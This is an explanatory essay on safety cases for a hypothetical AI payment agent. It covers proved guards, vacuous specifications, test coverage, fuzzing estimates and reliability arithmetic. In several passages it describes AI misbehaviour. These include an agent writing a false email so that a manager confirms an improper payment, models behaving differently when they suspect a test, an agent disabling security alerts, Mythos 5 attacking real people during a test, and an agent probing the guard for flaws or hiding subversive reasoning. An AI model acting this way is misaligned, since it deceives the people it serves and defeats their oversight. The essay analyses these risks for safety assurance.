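This is a small result, and Moon and Varshney present interfaces with dozens of actions as the next test. But Sankar and colleagues' guard already covers 43 tools, so the number of actions is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The description of the software is a greater concern, because it leaves out timing and programs that run at the same time. The proof would not show that two copies of the company's guard, sharing one `total`, could spend $6,000 in a day.

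### A specification that passed every check

An AI that writes a specification after reading the code may simply describe what the code does, mistakes included. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety properties without seeing the code. It worked from a description of the interface and a standard template of properties. Every specification then had to pass three checks:

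- Dafny had to be able to read it.
- When the process removed most of the content of the proof, verification had to fail. Otherwise the specification would demand almost nothing.
- When an AI introduced a plausible mistake into the proof, verification again had to fail.

For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible. The model noticed that the effects of the second example agent, which looks up documents to answer questions, did not match the fields in the template, and it left one field empty. The safety property was about the contents of that field, so it was vacuous, like the company's rule about suppliers with the status "new". The specification still passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing monitored the behaviour that the property was supposed to restrict.

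The same thing could happen at the company. Suppose the template requires a confirmation for every large payment in a list called `payments`, and engineers reuse it for a new agent that issues refunds. If the refunds go into a list called `refunds`, `payments` stays empty and the agent can refund any amount without confirmation.

When the model had no access to the code, it had to record the agent's effects under the template's names, so the property did apply to something. But this was a single case, and hiding the code may not always work. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every list in a safety property can contain something at some point in a real run. The company could add this check to its search for vacuous rules. The solver would also have to check whether the running software could ever put a large payment in the list, because checking only whether such a payment is conceivable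 would miss the problem.

### Harms that depend on meaning

Moon and Varshney's method covers only harms that the software can recognise from the action, the effect and its own records. They call the corresponding safety properties *boundary-enforceable*. For the payment agent, some harms fit this description much better than others:

| Harm | What the software would have to check | Can the proof exclude it? |
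|---|---|---|
| An unconfirmed payment above $500 | The amount and the confirmation record | Yes |
| More than $5,000 in payments in a day | The running total | Yes |
| An email to an unapproved address | The recipient | Yes |
| Payment for goods that never arrived | The warehouse's records | Only if the records are right |
| An email that reveals a customer's bank details | The text, including numbers spelled out or disguised | Only in part |
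| A false email that persuades its reader | What the text means and what the reader will believe | No |

The last harm can also undermine a rule that the engineers have proved. Suppose the agent sends a manager this email: "The replacement parts arrived this morning and I have checked them. Please confirm $4,800 today so that we avoid a late fee." No parts have arrived, but the manager is an approved recipient, so the email goes out. The manager believes it and confirms the payment. The guard then finds a genuine confirmation in its records, and the supplier gets the money. The theorem still holds because every step obeyed the policy.

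Guaranteed safe AI could in principle cover this case, because its world model can include the manager. But the engineers would have to decide what the manager might do after reading an email. If they allow for any response, the verifier will reject every email, because any of them might lead to a bad payment. If they assume that managers always check with the warehouse first, the proof will succeed, but its guarantee won't hold when a busy manager skips the check. They could estimate how often managers fail to check, but an agent trying to get the money would choose the wording most likely to make them skip the check.

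A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could describe human psychology and be certain of including everything an AI might exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful. The company could similarly forbid statements that the agent believes to be false. It would then not have to model the manager, but it would need a reliable way to read a trained network's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the network works. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to methods that work on the model itself.

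The company can sometimes turn a harm that depends on meaning into one that software can recognise. It could stop the agent from writing to managers and instead give it an action, `RequestConfirmation(invoice)`, that accepts only an invoice number. The confirmation screen would take everything else from the company's records, including the fact that the warehouse has received nothing. Similarly, if the agent never sees bank details and a separate program fills them in when a payment goes out, the agent's emails cannot reveal them, even with the digits disguised.

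These changes make the agent less useful. Some invoices are unusual for good reasons, such as a deposit that a supplier requires before it will build parts. The warehouse's records will show no delivery, and a manager who sees only those records may refuse a payment the company needs to make. The agent may have the supplier's explanation in its inbox, but it can no longer pass it on.

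## What test coverage measures

The company's managers cannot be certain that the first four premises are true. The fifth premise is that their remaining doubt is small and that they can estimate it. Testing seems to be a way to both reduce that doubt and estimate it. The proof about the guard assumes that the compiler, the database and the connecting code work, whereas a test runs them all together. For example, fuzzing exposed the bug in Lean's runtime, which the proofs about lean-zip had assumed was correct.

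A million successful tests may be nearly identical, so engineers also report *test coverage*. This is the share of the items on some list, such as lines of code or requirements, that the tests exercise. "100% coverage" means that the tests exercised every item on the list, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the engineers have tested everything.

### Statements, branches and conditions

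Suppose the guard contains this code:

```
if approved and (amount <= 500 or confirmed):
    send(amount)
```

The whole expression after `if` is a *decision*, and its three true-or-false parts are *conditions*. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain several measures, of which these are the most common:

- *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that the tests run. One test is enough here, such as an unconfirmed payment of $400 to an approved supplier.
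- *Branch coverage*, or decision coverage, also requires each decision to come out both true and false. A $400 payment to an unapproved supplier completes it.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

Now suppose the programmer forgot everything after `approved`. The guard would pay an approved supplier $70,000 without confirmation, but it would still pass both of the tests above. MC/DC takes four tests:

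| Test | Supplier approved | At most $500 | Confirmed | Guard should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the supplier, tests 1 and 3 only in the amount, and tests 3 and 4 only in the confirmation. The outcome differs within each pair. Test 3 would expose the programmer's mistake, because the faulty guard would allow a payment it should block.

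A decision with *n* separate conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2^*n*. With 20 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 21 tests and testing every combination takes 1,048,576. A computer running 100 tests a second could test every combination in about three hours, but with 36 conditions it would need about 22 years. Decisions that large are rare. In software from five aircraft systems, about 81% of the decisions that Hayhurst and colleagues list had only one condition, and two had 36 or more. DO-178B, the aviation standard that their tutorial explains, required MC/DC only for the most critical software, whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

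The 21 tests leave out more than a million combinations, so they can miss a mistake that affects only one of those combinations. This is not much of a problem for the guard, because its proof covers every combination, but it matters more for the unproved code that looks up invoices and sends payments to the bank.

Some aviation engineers complained that MC/DC was expensive and had little to do with safety. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, tried it on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a small satellite's orientation. They first tested the software against its specification, then used coverage tools to find the code these tests had missed, and wrote more tests for it. Most of the missed code handled errors such as a failed sensor.

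This work exposed several faults. One crashed the program when it handled a bad magnetometer reading. Another came from a change in how the software recorded whether the solar paddles were open. It had once used a single bit and now used four, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still checked for the old value. As a result, the software calculated the satellite's motion as if the open paddles were folded. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier tests.

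The coverage work took about 40% of the testing time. Dupuy and Leveson studied only one program and did not compare MC/DC with spending the same time on other tests. Their results are still good evidence that code that no test has run is a sensible place to look for faults.

### Why full coverage can miss any number of rules

A coverage tool can find only existing code that the tests skipped, such as the satellite's neglected code. It cannot detect that the company's guard has no code for prices the agent accepts by email.

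Coverage is the fraction of the written rules that the tests exercise, so a missing rule does not lower it. If the tests exercise all 10,000 rules, coverage is 100%, whether the company needed 10,001 rules or 20,000. If they exercise only 9,900, an engineer can raise coverage from 99% to 100% by deleting the other 100, which may include the ban on paying an invoice twice.

Aviation engineers partly solve this problem by using two lists, the requirements and the code. They write tests for every requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If nobody has turned a requirement into code, its test should fail. If the program contains code that no requirement asks for, the coverage tool will probably show that no test ran it. Dupuy and Leveson used this method to find features of the satellite's software that its specification had left out. But the email about the three-year price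 is on neither of the company's lists, and adding a list of hazards helps only if someone has thought of that hazard.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

High coverage might still be a sign that a set of tests finds ordinary faults well. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked this on five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from those the programs' developers had written, with 1,000 sets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). They also made thousands of *mutants*, copies of a program with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a missing instruction. A good set of tests should fail on many of the mutants.

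Test sets with higher coverage usually caught more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation was much weaker. For the program Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, where 1 would mean that the set with higher coverage always caught more mutants. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Across the five programs, the correlation among sets of the same size was typically low to moderate.

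Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the results hardly any better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that aviation's MC/DC rule might raise costs without improving quality, but their study is weak evidence for this because few of their random test sets came close to full coverage of any kind.

Holmes later joined a group that criticised this method. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that covering more code normally takes more tests, so holding the number of tests fixed is bound to weaken the correlation. Developers also don't pick tests at random until they reach a set number.

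Chen and colleagues instead built sets of tests for 231 real faults, adding a test only if it ran code that the earlier tests had not. On average, these sets were more likely to catch the fault than random sets of the same size. But when the researchers reduced sets that caught a fault to just enough tests to preserve the coverage, the smaller sets were much less likely to catch it. The company's engineers should therefore write another test when they find a line that no test has run, but they should not stop testing just because tests have run every line.

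A test can also run a line without checking the result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study by Zhang and Mesbah in which the number of such checks was strongly correlated with how many faults the tests caught.

The company will probably have an AI write most of its tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the earlier work with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models for 318 pieces of code that had once contained real bugs. When the models were given the repaired code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The number of tests made little difference. But the correlation was weak among sets of tests written by the same model.

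When the models saw code that still contained the bug, coverage poorly predicted whether their tests would catch it. In one example, a function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, but it returned "false" when the computer stored them in different formats. The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test requiring "false". That test covers the faulty line but would fail once someone fixed the bug. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the AI that wrote their safety properties for a similar reason. The company could likewise have its AI write tests from the English policy alone.

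### Fuzzing

People and AI models usually write a test with a particular situation in mind, but a fuzzer can generate tests without one. It might randomly change a few valid invoices, for example by deleting a character, repeating a field or replacing an amount with an enormous number, and feed each result to the program. Many fuzzers also record which path each input takes through the code. They keep any input that takes a new path and make further changes to it, so they gradually reach code deeper in the program.

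Fuzzing can reveal causes of failure that nobody anticipated, because no person chooses the inputs. But the fuzzer still needs a way to detect the failure. Crashes are easy to detect, and the engineers can add other checks, such as one that stops the program if the day's payments exceed $5,000. If nobody has written a check for payments to fraudsters, the fuzzer could trigger many such payments without reporting a failure.

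Suppose the company fuzzes a copy of its payment system for a week and nothing fails. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a way to estimate what the fuzzing has missed so far, using a method from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching new species has probably missed many others. But if each species caught so far has turned up dozens of times, probably few animals in the forest belong to a species not yet caught.

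In Böhme's main example, a "species" is a path through the program, together with whether the program crashed. If *f*₁ of these behaviours have occurred exactly once in *n* runs, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

*f*₁/*n*.

This follows from symmetry. When *n* + 1 runs are in random order, the last run shows something new exactly when no other run shows the same behaviour. Each run is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the number of behaviours that occur exactly once among the *n* + 1 runs, divided by *n* + 1. For large *n*, this is almost the same as *f*₁/*n*.

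Suppose the fuzzer has made 10 million runs and 40 behaviours have occurred exactly once. The estimate is

40/10,000,000 = 0.000004,

or one new behaviour in every 250,000 runs. If the program has not failed so far, a failure would itself be a new behaviour. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, the estimate is then also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, provided that the fuzzer can recognise one.

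### What the estimate assumes

The reasoning about random order works only if every run, including the next one, is a random draw from the same mix of inputs. The figure therefore applies to the fuzzer's next input but not to the company's next invoice. The agent makes about 5,000 payments a year, so it would take 50 years to make 250,000, but the managers can't conclude from this that they will see nothing new for decades.

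The company's *operating profile*, the mix of situations its system meets in real use and how often each occurs, may be quite different from the fuzzer's mix. A fuzzer that starts with invoices in dollars might almost never produce one in yen, while a new Japanese supplier would send only yen invoices. An agent looking for a gap would produce a mix even less like the fuzzer's.

The engineers could instead apply the same formula to real payments. If 10 behaviours occurred exactly once among last year's 5,000 payments, the estimate is 10/5,000, or one new behaviour in every 500 payments. This estimate is much higher than one in 250,000 and more relevant, though it still assumes that next year's payments will resemble last year's.

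Neither figure shows how many behaviours remain unseen. The fuzzer's result would fit 40 unseen behaviours that each occur once in 10 million runs, but also 4 million that each occur once in a trillion. The number of behaviours seen exactly twice, *f*₂, helps to distinguish such cases. Böhme uses a standard ecological formula that puts the number still unseen at about

*f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

If 20 behaviours have occurred twice, this gives 40²/(2 × 20) = 40.

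Böhme tried these methods by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The chance of a new path on the next input was therefore about 7 in a million, and the formula gave an estimated total of about 6,400 paths. After 24 hours the chance had dropped to about 0.8 in a million and the estimated total to about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the estimate had been too high at first and then too low.

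One reason for caution is that AFL builds on inputs that have worked before instead of drawing them independently. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that the tests would cover 71.7% of the library's statements five minutes later, but they covered 83.3%. Most of the other predictions for this library were within about a percentage point, and in trials on six programs the estimates generally improved as the fuzzing continued. Böhme also warns that all such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

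### The Space Shuttle's software

The Space Shuttle's flight software is a famous example of how few errors a large program can have when people write it carefully. Fishman (1996) reported in the *Fast Company* article *They Write the Right Stuff* that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each. The last 11 versions had a total of 17 errors, while he put the figure for comparable commercial software at 5,000.

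The Space Shuttle's software took 260 people and $35 million a year. They worked on one program for one customer, from 40,000 pages of specifications. One team wrote the code while another looked for errors in it, and together they found 99.9% of the errors before delivery. They had also recorded every error for almost 20 years, including how it got past each earlier check. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) notes that the Shuttle carried a backup system in case this software failed, and that no crew had ever needed it.

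Safety code for a much more capable AI might run to 10 million lines. At the rate of the last three Shuttle versions, it would contain

10,000,000/420,000 ≈ 24 errors.

This is a rough figure, partly because it depends on only three errors. Even if errors occur independently, three errors in three versions is consistent with a true average of about 0.2 to 2.9 per version, or between 5 and 70 errors in 10 million lines. The rate for the last 11 versions gives 37. The count also includes only errors found by 1996, and the newest versions had been in use for the shortest time. Fishman calls the software "bug-free" but then reports these errors. *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* (2014) responds by quoting *Software and the Challenge of Flight Control*, which says that "a mythology has arisen" about the software.

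A bigger problem is that most of each version was old code. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, changed only 6,366 lines, or 1.5% of the program. If a typical version changed about that much, and its one error was in the new part, the rate was one error per 6,366 new lines. Ten million new lines would then contain about 1,600 errors. The parts of a larger program can also interfere with one another in more ways, which could raise the number further. Machine-checked proofs would lower it, but only by ruling out errors that violate a proved property.

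The number of errors is also a poor guide to the harm they might do. During crew training, a rounding mistake in the Shuttle's software stopped its robot arm from moving. Fishman reports that the group then searched the rest of the code for the same kind of calculation and found eight more cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was in the routine that pointed the main antenna, and it could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical moment. The company could have an AI do a similar search after every fault its tests find.

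## How much confidence the evidence adds up to

The company's managers want to know whether the agent's chance of ruining the company is as low as 0.1% a year. They can't work this out from test coverage or from the Good–Turing estimate, which covers only inputs like those in the tests. The most direct evidence would be a long record of running without a failure.

### What a clean record can show

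Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rt*), and a system with a higher rate has an even smaller chance. To exclude rates above *r* with confidence *C*, engineers need a run so long that a system with rate *r* would complete it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

*e*^(−*rt*) = 1 − *C*, so *t* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*.

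For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the failure-free time needed is about 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. Software that controls an aircraft in flight may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Showing that the company's target of 0.1% a year had been met would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. One year without a disaster would rule out only rates above about three a year.

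Testing can give high confidence that a system meets a lower reliability target. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies. Engineers ran this kind of test on the software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after regulators had licensed it.

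A clean record is also weak evidence about periods much longer than itself. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, a system has only about an even chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. One way to get this result is to start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*),

which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. After one clean year, the chance of a clean century is about 1%.

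### Growth models and extra versions

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is a *reliability growth model*, a curve that engineers fit to a program's failure rate as they find and fix its bugs. They extend the curve to predict the reliability of the latest version without testing it for long.

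Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied such a model to data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights for software that handles ten inputs a second. Even if the model stayed accurate throughout, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before it predicted that rate, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

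The times are so long because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The latest fix may also have added a new fault, so for safety-critical software he recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the time it has run without failure since the fix.

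The other way is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority's answer. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

But the failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.

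Butler and Finelli show that no feasible experiment could confirm that better versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Extra versions usually make a system more reliable, as Littlewood points out, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case.

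Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in real use but that engineers can test quickly. The company's guard fits this exception. The agent makes about 5,000 payments a year, so 3,000 years is 15 million payments. At a tenth of a second each, the engineers could run them all through a copy of the payment system in 17 days. They would also need a reliable way to check whether the system handled each payment correctly. More importantly, they would have to invent 15 million realistic invoices.

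### Tests that do not match real use

All these calculations assume that the tests contain the same kinds of inputs, in the same proportions, as the system will meet in use. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that nobody could test a program in one environment and then calculate how reliable it would be in another. The engineers can model their test invoices on last year's, but those invoices can't include a type of fraud that criminals invent next year.

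Past performance is weaker evidence about an advanced AI, because people use it for work they could not automate before. If an agent handles invoices well, a company will probably let it negotiate contracts, but the clean record on invoices will be weak evidence of how well it negotiates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that no developer can put a model in every possible environment. It gives an example few testers would have thought of, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include them.

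Developers also replace their models often. When the company switches to a new model, the clean record describes only the old one, and OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The managers can still use the old record as a rough guide, but they can no longer apply the formula to it.

### Agents that recognise tests

Unlike an ordinary program, an advanced AI can behave differently because it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate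 of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

In the worst case, the agent behaves well whenever it thinks it may be in a test and badly otherwise. If it suspected a test in 90% of the simulated payments, only the other 10% would be evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The engineers would need ten times as many tests, and even those might not be enough, because the invoices that raised no suspicion might be unusual in other ways.

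There is also evidence that tests can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests did not give an accurate failure rate, but they were still useful for comparing models, because models with better test results tended to behave better in real use.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would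 harm real people. The company's agent might similarly mistake a real invoice for part of a test and send real money.

The managers could rely less on tests and more on watching the agent at work, but this may be getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

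None of this affects the proof about the guard, because the guard applies the same rules whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. The doubt is about harms the guard does not check for, such as an email that accepts a three-year price.

### The probability of perfection

A proof is another way to justify a very low failure rate. Testing can only show that failures are rare, but if a proof and all its assumptions are correct, the failures it covers never happen. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a component is perfect, but experts can estimate the probability that it is.

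Their main example is based on Sizewell B, which has two protection systems. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for a believable claim of perfection. The other is much simpler and hard-wired. Either can shut down the reactor. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails in a given emergency, and *p*B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

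The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the two systems cannot both fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. A flaw in the simple system is a permanent fact about its design. Once *p*A is known, learning of the flaw does not change the chance that the complex system fails in this particular emergency. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

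The last step would be wrong for two systems that both fail occasionally, because an emergency that one fails to handle is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the formula to a complex system with a simple monitor, which is closer to the company's arrangement. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous payment that the guard should block about once in ten years, and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect. The rate at which such payments get through is then at most

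0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

which is the managers' target. Supporting the first figure with 95% confidence takes about 30 years of clean running instead of 3,000, or 150,000 simulated payments. The company would still have to justify the 1%.

The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- The monitor must be simple. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, repeat that the product is a safe bound only if one component is simple enough to be possibly perfect.
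- The monitor must be able to prevent the harm by itself, so the agent must have no other route to the bank.
- Its flaws must not affect how often the main system fails. A reactor doesn't look for faults in its protection system, but an agent might look for faults in the guard and attempt a forbidden payment only when it finds one. The risk could then be as high as the full 1%, ten times the target.
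- Anything that could defeat both components needs a separate term.

Littlewood and Rushby call the probability of such a common failure *C* (here a risk, not a confidence level) and put the total at no more than

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

For a reactor, they suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *p*B, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved *p*A and *p*B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common failures, so better proofs would soon stop lowering the total. At the company, a false entry in the supplier database could mislead both the agent and the guard, so its probability belongs in *C*.

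### How that number depends on unforeseen errors

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection by the critical properties that the engineers *should* have written down. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply this idea to systems that run continuously and must meet deadlines, and they state that their results assume the deadlines are right. An expert who puts the chance of imperfection at 1% is also judging how likely the specification is to contain errors, including errors nobody has thought of.

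Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible for a suitable component. They also admit that, because the idea was new, nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Their figures are for a very simple component, and the number of rules makes a large difference. Suppose reviewers independently miss a mistake in one rule in every thousand. The chance that a guard has no mistaken rule is then:

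| Rules in the guard | Chance that none is mistaken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Most mistakes would not ruin the company, but even if only one in a hundred could, the chance of a ruinous mistake among 10,000 rules is still about 10%. This is a strong reason to prove a few short properties, such as the daily limit, in a small separate program that must approve every payment. A claim of 99% confidence that ten rules are all correct might be believable, but each rule the company adds to the guard makes a mistake more likely.

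The table covers only mistakes in rules that somebody wrote. There is no similar calculation for missing rules, because nobody knows how many are missing or how often they would matter.

Such a number can leave out mistaken assumptions in the specification, as an incident in 1997 shows. The pilots of American Airlines flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. The designers of a monitor that checked for faulty data had assumed that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees a second. It rolled faster than that during the stalls, so the monitor treated the equipment carrying the data as failed and reset it. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked exactly as specified. The displays would have gone blank even if an engineer had proved the monitor correct and assigned it a tiny probability of imperfection.

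Running without losses can raise the probability that the guard is perfect, but mainly by ruling out flaws that would have shown up quickly. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that the guard has a serious flaw. If such a flaw would cause a loss about once a year, three years without a loss would reduce that chance to about 0.6%. If it would cause a loss only once in 1,000 years, the chance would hardly change. Proofs are most valuable against flaws that rarely cause losses, as long as those flaws violate a property that somebody thought to prove.

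### Adding up the doubts

A safety case depends on several claims at once, so its authors have to combine their doubts about each one. Suppose the managers are 95% confident in each of the five premises. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The premises may not be independent. A careless team, for example, might make mistakes in both the proofs and the specification. But the managers can still set limits on the probability that all five premises are true. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, and the chance that all five are true is at least 75%. That chance is also at most 95%, because all five together cannot be more likely to be true than any one of them.

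Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule for systems with two components as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an expert is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

A 77% chance that the argument is sound does not mean a 23% chance of disaster, because the agent might do no harm even if a premise is false. Take the invented figures of a 0.1% annual risk of ruin when the guard works as hoped and 2% without a guard. If one false premise makes the guard useless, which is pessimistic, the overall risk is

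0.77 × 0.1% + 0.23 × 2% ≈ 0.5%.

The guard still cuts the risk to about a quarter, so it is well worth having. But the remaining risk is five times the managers' target. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so the total would be almost the same even if the risk with a working guard were zero. The managers would need 99% confidence in each premise to be 95% confident in the whole argument, however the premises are related.

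The five premises also don't deserve equal confidence. Machine-checked proofs and careful testing can justify a high figure for the first. The third, that the rules exclude every serious way of failing, deserves a much lower one when the agent can write free text. If the managers gave it 50%, they could be at most 50% confident that all five premises hold. If they gave each of the others 95% and the premises were independent, the total would be about 41%, and more work on the proofs would hardly raise it.

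### Recording reasons for doubt

A single percentage does not tell the managers what to do next. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States developed a method called *eliminative argumentation*, in which engineers list specific reasons why an argument might be wrong and try to eliminate each one. They call these reasons *defeaters*. A defeater may concern the claim, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. For the guard, the list might include these:

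| Reason for doubt | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach the bank without the guard | Switch the guard off and try to make a payment |
| The proof tool skipped a module | Add a false claim to the module and see whether the tool rejects it |
| Next year's payments differ from the simulated ones | Watch for new types of payment and stop the agent when one appears |

Engineers then report how many of the listed doubts they have eliminated, for example eight out of ten. That score doesn't mean the system is 80% likely to be safe, since one of the two remaining doubts might be fatal. The list is useful because critics can add to it and engineers can act on it. It can't include doubts that nobody has thought of, so the company would still need an allowance for the unknown, similar to the limit that British nuclear assessors put on their claims.

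### What AI developers claim

AI developers have begun to make arguments of this kind, though usually without an overall probability. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of its models taking harmful actions on their own and so contributing to a later catastrophe. OpenAI writes that it bases its decisions on tests, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. It plans to make the last of these a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

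Outsiders are also starting to check some of the claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give the models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
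- If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect it.

It matters less if one of these claims is false than if one of the company's five premises is. If training did encourage subversion, for example, monitors might still catch it before it led to disaster. But a single cause could undermine several of the claims. A model that recognises tests might pass the strongest ones, and if it also concealed its reasoning, its record of internal use would look clean as well. Treating the four pieces of evidence as independent would then exaggerate their combined strength, as it did with the 27 versions of one program.

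The claims also concern the model's own behaviour, for which the evidence is mostly tests and observation, with no proof like the one for the guard.

### Whether the numbers mislead

Some engineers think it is better not to give such probabilities at all. The committee behind DO-178B, the aviation software standard, considered methods for estimating the probability of errors that remain after verification, but did not trust any of them enough to set a numerical requirement. A number can look like a measurement when it is only an opinion. A manager who saw the 77% in a report, for example, might not realise that it comes from five invented figures of 95%.

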